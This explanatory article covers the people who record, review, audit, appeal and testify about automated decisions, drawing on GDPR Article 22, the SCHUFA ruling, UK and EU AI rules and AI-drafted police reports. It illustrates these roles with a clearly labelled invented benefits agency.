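# The people who check, record, audit, review and testify about automated decisions

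## How a machine output becomes a decision that binds someone

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, without a human seriously weighing the result. Lenders use it to refuse loans, ride-hailing platforms to block drivers, and public agencies to look for benefit payments that seem too high. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces its regulation to a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour on automated processing alone. A European directive generalised the idea in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018.

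Often, though, the software supplies only an output (a score, flag, match, ranking, draft or proposed decision), and people handle that output before it takes effect or long afterwards. Their work falls into seven jobs:

- The record-keeper preserves what anyone will need to reconstruct a decision later, and vouches that nobody has altered it.
- The reviewer approves, changes or rejects a single output before it takes effect.
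- The case investigator, such as a fraud officer or a detective, gathers independent evidence on a case that software has flagged.
- The auditor tests a system or its use against stated criteria and reports an opinion, without deciding individual cases.
- The appeal officer, inside or outside the organisation, reconsiders a decision after the affected person challenges it.
- The system investigator finds out why an automated system caused harm and whom it affected.
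- The expert witness gives a court or tribunal a specialist opinion on how an output came about and how far it deserves reliance.

People commonly assume that all seven act before the decision, like a row of checkpoints. Most of them don't.

### From a payroll entry to a final debt

Suppose a benefits agency runs software over 100,000 claims a month. The software flags 5,000 of them as overpaid, and 2,000 of those flags are wrong. A manager could truthfully say that 40% of the flags are wrong or that only 2% of all claims are wrongly flagged. When the software raises the flags, nobody at the agency knows which 2,000 are wrong. One of them is on the claim of a part-time cleaner whose employer reported two months' wages in a single entry.

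1. The software reads her payroll data. Anyone who corrects the entry now ends the matter, but nobody yet has a reason to look at it.
2. The software produces an output, here a score for how likely it is that the agency overpaid her. Nothing has happened to her so far.
3. Her score lies above a threshold that someone at the agency chose, so her claim joins the 5,000 flags. Whoever chose that threshold settled the treatment of thousands of claims without opening one. A reviewer can still reject the flag, and a case investigator can still ring the employer.
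4. The agency performs the official act: it establishes that she owes the money. This is the first legal effect, and from here on a correction has to undo something.
5. The agency sends her a notice with the amount, the reasons and the way to object. The time limit for a challenge commonly runs from this notice. The agency can still withdraw the debt if someone spots the mistake.
6. She challenges the debt, and an appeal officer reconsiders it. Depending on the rules for that benefit, the agency may already be taking instalments out of her payments.
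7. The debt becomes final when her last appeal fails, or when the time limit passes without one. Only exceptional routes remain, such as a court that agrees to reopen the case or an agency that corrects every affected claim after an investigation.

The last step happens without anyone acting. If the cleaner never opens the letter, her incorrect debt becomes as final as a correct one. None of the seven steps covers the 95,000 claims that the software didn't flag, where it may have missed real overpayments. Someone has to test the whole system to find those.

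Reviewers and case investigators usually work between the threshold and the official act. Appeal officers work between the first effect and finality. The record-keeper has to start at the first step, because everyone else depends on the records that survive from it. Auditors can start at any time, including before launch. System investigators and expert witnesses may start years after the debt became final.

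A ruling on automated decisions can come years after they take effect, as it did for Uber's drivers. The association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority, which led the case because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. The software had deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), so the ruling came four to eight years after the drivers lost access to their work.

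The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when the software blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber disputes the decision, and its spokesperson told Reuters that company policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Both statements could be true if the reviews came only after the block took effect, or if Uber's practice differed from its policy. Uber has appealed, so the fine itself is now at step six.

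### When a score already counts as the decision

The leading authority on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. The Court held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. The outcome has to count as a decision, software alone has to have produced it, and it has to change the person's legal position or affect her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A debt to the invented agency is clearly a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

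A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The CJEU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. European data protection authorities had read it the same way in their 2017 guidelines, and the European Commission later tried to change that reading, as Rijo notes. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

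A public agency would normally need the exception for decisions that the law authorises, and the preamble expressly mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The authorising law must contain its own safeguards. The Court interprets these as including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and challenge the decision.

Article 22 involves people at two separate points. If a reviewer seriously considers the cleaner's flag before the debt exists, her case falls outside the article, provided the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. This requires the reviewer to have the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The "human intervention" listed among the safeguards comes later, when the cleaner can demand it after software alone has decided against her. An agency that offers a helpline and an appeal form has therefore not put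 a person into the original decision.

The central question in the SCHUFA case was what counts as the decision. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If the Court had accepted that last point, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have that information.

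The Court treated the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". When the recipient draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score already falls under Article 22.

An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that much of this rests on the factual finding. That seems right, and it limits the ruling. A score that a bank weighs against other evidence, and often departs from, would not obviously count as a decision. If the invented agency bought its flags from an outside company and turned nearly every flag into a debt, the company's flag could itself be the decision. If the agency runs the software itself, it cannot shift responsibility to a second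 organisation, and the question becomes whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

Trade secrecy has since also become a weaker ground for withholding an explanation. In February 2025 the same Court ruled (case C-203/22, summarised by Rijo) that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret cannot simply refuse to answer, but must put the claim before the competent authority or a court.

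### The United Kingdom's version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with four new articles in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. She reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

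Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data. These decisions may be fully automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The article also prohibits fully automated decisions where the decision-maker relies on recognised legitimate interests, a newer legal ground for using data.

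Article 22C lists the safeguards for decisions that remain allowed. The organisation must inform people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and to add to the safeguards.

Under the EU text, the invented agency would need a law that authorises software to raise debts on its own. Under the UK text, the agency could generally let software do this without such a law, as far as these four articles go, if it used only income data and gave claimants the Article 22C safeguards. Article 22B would apply once the calculation took disability or illness into account.

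Police and other law-enforcement bodies have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. If telling the person about a decision would, for example, prejudice a criminal investigation, the force may skip the usual safeguards, provided it then reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement.

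Official guidance on all this is unfinished. The ICO published ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)|its draft

 on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer, with a statutory code not expected to take effect until 2027. In November the regulator still listed its guidance as forthcoming, in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

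### Deciding and supervising

A person can take part in a decision or oversee a system that decides without her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates these roles causally, by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, she is "in the loop". If it would, but she could step in to change the result, she is "on the loop".

The invented agency could build either a gate or a switch. With a gate, no debt arises until an officer signs. With a switch, every flag becomes a debt after a waiting period unless an officer stops it. The two designs may look identical when staff keep up with the flags. If staff fall behind by 5,000 flags, the gate leaves them undecided, while the switch turns them all into debts, 2,000 of them wrong. A debt that went through the switch without an officer reviewing it would also be hard to describe as anything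 but solely automated.

Timing also matters for the switch. A supervisor who checks a batch before the agency releases it can still protect the cleaner, but one who reads the logs a week after release can only improve the treatment of later claimants.

Baum and Laux map this distinction onto two EU laws. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for a gate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which Baum and Laux see as the job of a switch, someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene. They argue that a good switch may protect people better than a gate whose keeper approves everything. Their point about rubber-stamping is sound, but the contrast between the two laws is probably less sharp than they suggest, since the European authorities already refuse, in their guidelines, to count a token review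 under Article 22. Their taxonomy is a conceptual proposal, and no court has adopted it in the rulings described here.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the vocabulary more loosely. *Humans in the Loop* defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which would include an adviser whose agreement is not required. They also warn that correcting errors is only one reason to put a person there. Others are to take responsibility, to preserve the dignity of the person affected, or to slow the process down. An agency will struggle to judge its reviewers' work if it has not decided which of these purposes they serve.

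The duty in Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions to grant or reclaim essential public benefits, and the later date applies to AI built into certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The invented agency's software, if it counts as AI, would probably fall under the December 2027 date, but Article 22 of the GDPR already binds the agency.

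### Five powers

What someone can do for the cleaner depends on which power the job carries.

| Power | Who usually holds it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| To preserve | Record-keeper | Judging whether the decision was right |
| To stop or change one case | Reviewer, and a case investigator with authority to close a file | Repairing other cases with the same fault |
| To report on a system | Auditor, system investigator | Cancelling anyone's debt |
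| To annul | Appeal officer with that authority, or a court | Helping people who never challenged, in most cases |
| To give an opinion | Expert witness | Deciding the case |

Stopping and annulling are easy to confuse because both leave the person owing nothing. A reviewer who stops the flag prevents the debt from arising. An appeal officer who annuls the debt removes one that already exists, and someone must then return any instalments already paid and correct any record that other offices have copied. After annulling a debt, some appeal bodies can substitute their own decision, while others can only send the case back to the agency.

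The power to act on findings also varies. An auditor hired by the agency may be unable to make it act on the report. A public regulator may be able to investigate and punish, as the Dutch authority did with Uber, but fining a company does not by itself restore a driver's lost income. At the invented agency, an appeal officer could annul the cleaner's debt without correcting that month's other 1,999 wrong flags. An auditor could find the payroll fault that produced many of them but have no authority to cancel any of those flags.

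## Keeping a record from which the decision can be reconstructed

Anyone who later wants to test the cleaner's debt properly needs to know what the agency knew and did at the time. The record-keeper preserves this in a decision record, which contains the inputs, software version, output, human actions and reasons for a single decision. The record is good enough if someone who never worked on the case can work out from it alone what happened and why.

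The job has six steps:

1. Decide which questions people will later ask.
2. Capture the answers at the moment of decision.
3. Protect the record from alteration.
4. Set a deletion date later than the last date for an appeal or a court claim.
5. Suspend deletion when a dispute begins.
6. Produce the record on request and certify it.

### From questions to fields

The cleaner will ask why she owes the money. An appeal officer will want to know whether the reviewer saw her payslips, and an auditor may ask how often reviewers rejected flags that month. A system investigator will need to find every other claim that the same software version handled. A record-keeper who keeps only what the software logs can answer some of these questions, but will probably miss what the people did.

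The entries below are invented, like the agency.

| Field | Entry in the cleaner's record |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Claim number; output created 3 March, 02:14 |
| Inputs, as the software received them | Copy of the payroll entry, with its source and date |
| Software version and settings | Version 4.2; threshold 0.70 |
| Output | Score 0.81; overpayment of €1,240 proposed |
| Reviewer and authority | Officer 117, who may reject a flag without asking anyone |
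| Material actually viewed | Score page and payroll summary opened; payslips not opened |
| Reviewer's time | File opened 10:02:10; debt approved 10:03:25 |
| Changes | None |
| Reasons | "Wages above the monthly limit" |
| Official act and notice | Debt established 5 March; exact text of the letter; proof of sending |
| Later events | Appeals, corrections, instalments, and everyone who opened the record |

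The record must contain a copy of the inputs because the source can change. If the employer corrects the payroll entry a week later and the record holds only a link to it, anyone who follows the link will find two ordinary months and no reason for the flag.

Software changes too. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They note that suppliers alter a model and its instructions after release, while the organisations using it alter the documents it searches. The system a regulator inspects may therefore be different a week later.

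An appeal officer can see from the record that the cleaner's reviewer spent 75 seconds on her file and never opened the payslips, which would have shown that the double entry covered two months. If the record held only a signature, the officer would have to ask the reviewer, who may have handled thousands of flags since. Recorded times need some caution, because a reviewer who left a file open for twenty minutes may have been studying it carefully or talking on the phone. A very short time, such as four seconds on a thirty-page file, is harder to reconcile with a proper review.

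Reviewers should write down their reasons before the debt takes effect, and the system should timestamp them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether those reasons led to the decision or were written to defend it after an appeal arrived. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, also recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and the changes that users make.

Evidence of the reviewer's authority is easy to neglect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises teams that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention and where a difficult case goes next.

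### Records of the whole process

Even a perfect record of the cleaner's case would not show why the agency chose a threshold of 0.70, or whether anyone had tried the software on part-time workers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore propose keeping records of the whole process, including what people do in it. They call a process reviewable if its records let others assess both individual decisions and the process itself.

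The idea comes from English administrative law. When judges review an official's decision, they mostly examine how the official reached it, not its merits. For instance, they ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. To apply this test to a decision made by software, a judge needs to know which data the software's designers selected and which data it was given in that case. The judge can usually find this out without understanding the model's mathematics.

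Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- **Commissioning:** why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it foresaw, and what it agreed with the supplier.
- **Model building:** where the data came from, which choices the developers made and rejected, and how the system performed in tests.
- **Decision-making:** instructions to staff, inputs and outputs, what people did with them, and what followed for the person affected.
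- **Investigation:** audits, their findings, any repairs, and what the organisation disclosed to whom.

An agency that wants access to its supplier's records should obtain that right in the contract, before it buys. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because a supplier owned the system and intellectual property law protected it.

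They also insist on recording what staff really do, since daily practice often departs from the manual. But they don't want organisations to record everything, only information that is accurate, proportionate, and relevant and comprehensible to the people who will use it. Too much material can make the answer hard to find, while a partial record can lead people to the wrong cause. If the invented agency logged its software in detail but recorded almost nothing about its reviewers, most failures would look like software failures.

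The framework is a persuasive way to find gaps, though Cobbe and colleagues did not test it in a working organisation. They do not specify the exact fields, which depend on the system and its purpose.

### Police reports without a first draft

The record behind an AI-drafted police report is incomplete when nobody keeps what the software wrote. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes audio from an officer's camera and drafts a narrative from the transcript. The officer then edits and signs it.

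In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing those reports, did not keep its drafts. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, only the edited version was kept.

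*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error that Australian police caught while trying Draft One on an old case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. If that sentence had reached a signed report, the footage would still have shown it to be false. But without the first draft, nobody could have established whether the software or the officer had introduced the error, so the force would not have known whether to correct the software or question the officer.

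Without the AI's draft, reviewers also can't see how much officers edit. In Warren, Michigan, officers need to write only 10% of each narrative, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. If the force keeps no drafts, a supervisor can't tell text that an officer checked and left alone from text that nobody read.

Some forces could not find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report and found more than 3,000 with a keyword search.

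A disclosure that AI was used does not show which parts of a report it wrote. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two Arizona cases from late 2026 in which this mattered to a court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel. He released a drink-driving suspect after finding that he could not weigh the officer's statement without knowing how much of it AI had written. In a domestic disturbance case, he found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight for much the same reason. The police force in the second case knows of no other commissioner in the county who takes this view, so it may not spread. Still, a saved draft would have shown him much of what he wanted to know.

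California now requires police agencies to keep such a record when AI drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. According to *California SB 524*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail identifying who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The report itself must name each AI program, state that AI helped to write it, and carry the officer's signature verifying that he reviewed it and that the facts are true.

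The law does not require agencies to keep later drafts or log who made each edit, although Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* describes the law as covering who edited the report. Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what changed, but not when or why.

Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts. The option is off by default so that agencies can first update their retention rules, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). Even with the option on, an agency can lose drafts that California requires it to keep. One setting deletes drafts when the footage expires, and Axon advises against using it where reports must be kept longer than footage. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative during a partial sealing also deletes the original draft, unless someone downloads it first.

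Draft One also does not store the extra details that officers can type or speak before it writes the text. The log shows only whether the officer supplied any. If the first draft contains a false statement that is not in the recording, an investigator may be unable to tell whether it came from the software or the officer.

A signed report does not prove that the officer watched the footage. In Axon's system, people in new staff roles cannot play footage until an administrator gives them permission, but they can still generate draft reports from the transcript. The record should therefore list the material the officer viewed.

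### Showing that nobody altered the record

Suppose the cleaner appeals, and someone at the agency adds a convincing reason to her file the next morning. Two tools can expose this.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. The record-keeper calculates the hash when the system captures the record and repeats the calculation later. If the two hashes match, the file has almost certainly not changed.

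The original hash must be stored where people who can edit the file cannot reach it. Otherwise they could alter the record and replace the hash to match. The system can also chain the records by calculating each new hash from the new record and the previous hash. If someone then changes or removes an old record, every later hash stops matching. Someone could still delete the newest records without breaking the chain, so the agency should deposit the latest hash with an outside body every day.

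Hashing can't show who changed a file or whether its contents were true to begin with. To help identify who changed it, the agency needs an access log listing everyone who opened, exported, changed or deleted a record. Cobbe and colleagues recommend logging access to this kind of material. In the cleaner's case, the failed hash would reveal an alteration and the access log would show who opened the file that morning. System administrators should not be able to edit the log of their own activity.

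Honest corrections are possible in such a system. The person correcting a record adds a dated entry and leaves the old one in place.

### Six months or six years

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act sets minimum record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the supplier's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. Systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, must also log the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match, and who verified the result.

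Article 19 requires providers, who develop the system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). The logging duty has the same postponed start dates as the oversight duty in Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, so it will not bind the invented agency before December 2027.

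An agency could comply with all this and still be unable to reconstruct the decision behind the cleaner's debt. The purposes in Article 12 concern the system's safety and operation, so a compliant log need not contain a reviewer's reasons or the text of a letter. Six months may also be far too short a time to keep the log, since the Dutch ruling against Uber came years after the drivers lost their accounts.

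An agency should keep the record until at least the latest date on which someone could challenge the decision. Suppose its claimants have one month to appeal, or thirteen with a good excuse, and six years to bring a court claim. The agency should then keep the record for six and a half years, which covers the court deadline and allows six months for claims that arrive at the last minute. It should count from whichever event starts the legal time limit. If that event is the notice and the agency counts from the date of the score, it will delete some records too early.

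As soon as a dispute looks likely, the record-keeper should override the schedule with a legal hold, an instruction that nobody may delete anything relevant until further notice, without waiting for court papers. The hold must cover relevant material wherever it is stored, including email, backups and the supplier's servers, and she has to check that automatic deletion has stopped. If the cleaner complains only about her own amount, a hold on her file may be enough, but if she alleges that the software misreads combined payroll entries, the hold should cover every claim with such an entry.

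### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Long retention conflicts with data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also requires them to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult after they have deleted the evidence. The AI Act does not resolve this conflict, because data protection law can override its six-month minimum retention period.

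The GDPR does allow data to be kept for legal claims. An organisation may refuse to erase data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a claim. A person who needs the data for her own claim can ask the organisation to restrict its use instead of deleting it. The cleaner may want her file kept for longer than the agency wants to keep it.

Volume is often the more practical problem. If the agency kept full records of all 100,000 monthly claims for six and a half years, it would hold 7.8 million records. Keeping only those of the 5,000 claims flagged each month would reduce that to 390,000. But an auditor looking for missed overpayments needs unflagged claims too, so the agency could also keep full records of a random 1,000 of those each month, adding 78,000, and delete the detailed logs of the others much sooner.

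Removing names is another way to reduce the risk, but it defeats the purpose of reconstructing a decision. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares Draft One's drafts with the submitted reports, removes personal details and stores a summary of the edits. These summaries may help Axon improve the product, but nobody could use them to reconstruct one person's report.

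### When an agent takes many steps

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in a series of steps it partly chooses itself. The invented agency might let an agent look up the cleaner's employer, search her earlier claims, read a document and draft the debt letter. A record of only the input and the final output would then leave out most of what happened.

For each step, the record needs to include the instruction the agent was following, the tool it used, the exact material the tool returned, and any action the agent took outside the system. It should also list the agent's permissions and mark where a person approved something. If one agent passes work to another, the record should include the message between them. The agent's explanation of its own choice is worth storing, but only as another output, because it may not describe what produced the choice.

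Running the agent again is a poor substitute for logging what it did, because the same request can produce different text and the databases the agent searched will have changed.

Records of longer chains are also more likely to have gaps. If an agent takes 12 steps on each case and the system logs each step properly 99% of the time, the chance of a complete record is 0.99¹², or about 89%, assuming the faults are independent. Of 5,000 flagged claims, about 570 would have incomplete records.

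### Producing and certifying the record

When a request arrives, the record-keeper searches every relevant system, recalculates the hashes and exports a copy that the recipient can read. She also notes what she released, to whom, when and on what legal basis.

She then signs a certificate, in which she should explain how the system captured the record, where she searched, whether the hashes matched and what is missing. The signer vouches for the record, not the decision, so the reviewer whose work is in question should not sign. Since 2017, US federal courts have accepted such certificates from a qualified person for many electronic records under Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so that person often does not have to testify just to show that the records are genuine. The other side can still challenge the certificate or dispute what the record proves.

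A certificate is worthless if the record-keeper signs it based only on the agency's manual. She has to test the system to know that it captured what the manual describes.

### Rebuilding 50 past decisions

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, so published research gives an agency little to rely on here. But an agency can measure its own records fairly cheaply.

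The invented agency picks 50 decisions at random from the past two years' flagged claims. It gives the stored records to an employee who worked on none of them and may not call anyone. For each decision, she must find out what the software received, which version and threshold applied, what it produced, what the reviewer viewed and changed, what the reasons were, and what the agency told the claimant. The agency sets these questions in advance and counts a decision as reconstructed only if she can answer all of them.

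She can reconstruct 41 of the 50 decisions, or 82%. The 95% interval (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 69% to 90%. If a typical month resembles the sample, around 900 of its 5,000 flagged claims have inadequate records, though the true number could plausibly be from about 500 to 1,500. A decision that can be reconstructed may still be wrong, as in the case of the cleaner, whose record is complete but whose debt is a mistake.

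The agency can learn more from the nine failures than from the percentage. Four of them lack a software version, and all four date from the two weeks after an update. This suggests that a single fault affected every claim the software processed in those two weeks, so the agency should check them all instead of estimating from the sample. It may be able to recover the missing version from the supplier's release dates.

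Three more failures come from one team. The reasons field in each file reads "agreed", and the system has no record of what the reviewers opened because they had been working from printed summaries, although the manual required them to use the screen. Nobody can recover what they saw, and the record-keeper would have certified the files as complete if she had relied on the manual.

In the eighth case, the payroll figures in the record no longer produce the stored score, because the system saved a link to the payroll database rather than a copy of the figures, and the employer has since corrected the entry. The agency needs to store copies from now on and should search for other flags whose inputs have changed.

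The ninth claimant had an appeal open when the supplier deleted its logs after six months. The record-keeper had placed a hold on the agency's file but never told the supplier. She has to tell the appeal officer what is missing and why, so that the claimant does not suffer for the agency's mistake.

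## Reviewing an output before it takes effect

Until Officer 117 approved the cleaner's flag, after 75 seconds and without opening her payslips, the agency could still have dropped the matter.

A proper review has five steps, illustrated here with the cleaner's file. Suppose the invented agency pays a benefit of €1,240 a month, and claimants lose it for any month in which they earn more than €1,000. The cleaner's employer reported €1,800 for February in a single entry, but her payslips show that she earned €900 in January and €900 in February.

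1. Confirm the identity and the data. The reviewer compares the name, date of birth and claim number with the payroll entry, because software that matches records can attach a namesake's wages to a claim. She also looks for slips that a person spots quickly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, mentions a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is confidential.
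2. Read the source material. This means the payslips, the claim form and anything the cleaner has sent in, not the software's summary of them.
3. Form a view of the case and write it down. Here the question is whether she earned more than €1,000 in February.
4. Test the output against the legal rule. Developers can lose some of a policy's nuance when they turn it into code, as the Dutch authority points out, and the reviewer can put it back. The invented rule concerns what the cleaner earned in a month, but the software used what her employer reported in that month. If the rule counted wages when the employer paid them, the software could be right and the payslips might not help her.
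5. Approve, change, reject or escalate the output, and give reasons.

A reviewer changes an output when the overpayment is real but the amount or the month is wrong. She escalates when she lacks the authority to decide, or when the file doesn't contain enough evidence and a case investigator has to gather more. She should also escalate when she suspects that other files have the same fault. In the cleaner's case, she would reject the flag and report the combined payroll entry to whoever can put similar claims on hold.

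Officer 117's reason, "Wages above the monthly limit", only restates the output. A useful reason gives the evidence and the rule: "€1,800 covers two months; payslips show €900 for each; limit €1,000; no overpayment." The agency should ask for this much detail whether reviewers approve or reject a flag. If only rejections need an explanation, approving is less work, and reviewers with long queues will be tempted to approve.

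### Seeing the score before or after

The reviewer could form her view before she sees the score or afterwards, and there is a decent case for each order.

A reviewer who sees the system's score first, say 0.81, may read the file looking for whatever justifies it. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias. The Dutch authority describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and finds that he shows too little leadership, while software has given him a 9 based on his cover letter. The assessor has only experience to set against a precise number, and may start to doubt that experience. If the assessor had written down a judgement before seeing the 9, they could still change it, but the record would show the change.

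On the other hand, the output can save time by pointing to the relevant month and entry. A reviewer who has to search a year of payslips for the problem may run out of time or miss something that the software found. She also can't test the software's reasoning without seeing it. Even if the score is hidden, she knows that the software flagged the file, because only flagged files reach her queue. The agency could remove that clue by mixing in unflagged claims, but reviewing 500 of them at 40 minutes each would take 333 hours, nearly a quarter of the team's month.

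The invented agency could reasonably show the output in two stages. The screen first shows the documents and the month in question, without the score or the proposed amount. The reviewer enters her own figure, which for the cleaner would be €0. She then sees the software's €1,240, and if she changes her figure she explains why. Reviewers can defeat this by entering the same first figure in every case, so a supervisor needs to check those figures now and then. The next section covers experiments on how strongly a suggestion sways people.

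Another design gives the person and the software different questions to answer. In the Dutch authority's example of a delivery company, software uses the customer's rating to determine whether a complaint needs investigation, while an assessor judges whether the complaint is specific and serious. The company decides only after both have finished.

### The UK regulator's draft criteria

A reviewer may complete all five steps and the law may still not treat their involvement as meaningful. The UK regulator, the ICO, set out draft criteria on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making). The criteria are below, beside the invented record of the cleaner's review.

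| Draft criterion | The cleaner's review |
|---|---|
| Review while the outcome can still change | Met: the officer acted before the debt existed |
| Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Met on paper: the officer could reject a flag without asking anyone |
| Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Unknown: the record has no entry for training |
| Attention to the relevant data and factors | Doubtful: the officer saw a payroll summary but no payslips |
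| Involvement every time someone makes a decision about a person | Met for her file only if the other criteria are; the agency must show the same for every other debt |

As the last row shows, spot checks can't replace review, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The ICO also doesn't count the work of people who only type in the data, or of those who designed the system, since the designers finished long before the decision was made. It tells organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

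The criteria are still a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The final guidance will not be binding, but courts will have to take the later statutory code into account in relevant cases (Mondaq, 2026). An agency that designs its reviews now should expect some of the wording to change.

The Dutch authority published the final version of its guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The UK and Dutch drafts contain nearly the same example, but they differ in what reviewers have to consider. In the UK version, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and a manager reviews "that data" before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful. In the Dutch version, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late,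 and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

The Dutch assessor used a fact that was not in the clocking-in data. The Dutch authority wants assessors to be able to consider such facts, and warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if they cannot. The ICO asks reviewers to consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based". A literal reading could let Officer 117 stop at the payroll summary. The ICO may not intend such a narrow reading, since it calls its criteria non-exhaustive, but an agency would be wise to follow the Dutch approach. It protects the claimant better, and checking the payslips takes only a few minutes.

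Reviewers should limit how much information they seek. The Dutch authority notes that asking for more can burden the person affected by the decision, and that data protection law restricts what reviewers may collect, especially about matters such as health. It also concedes that people have their own biases and that an algorithm can sometimes assess a particular factor better than a person can.

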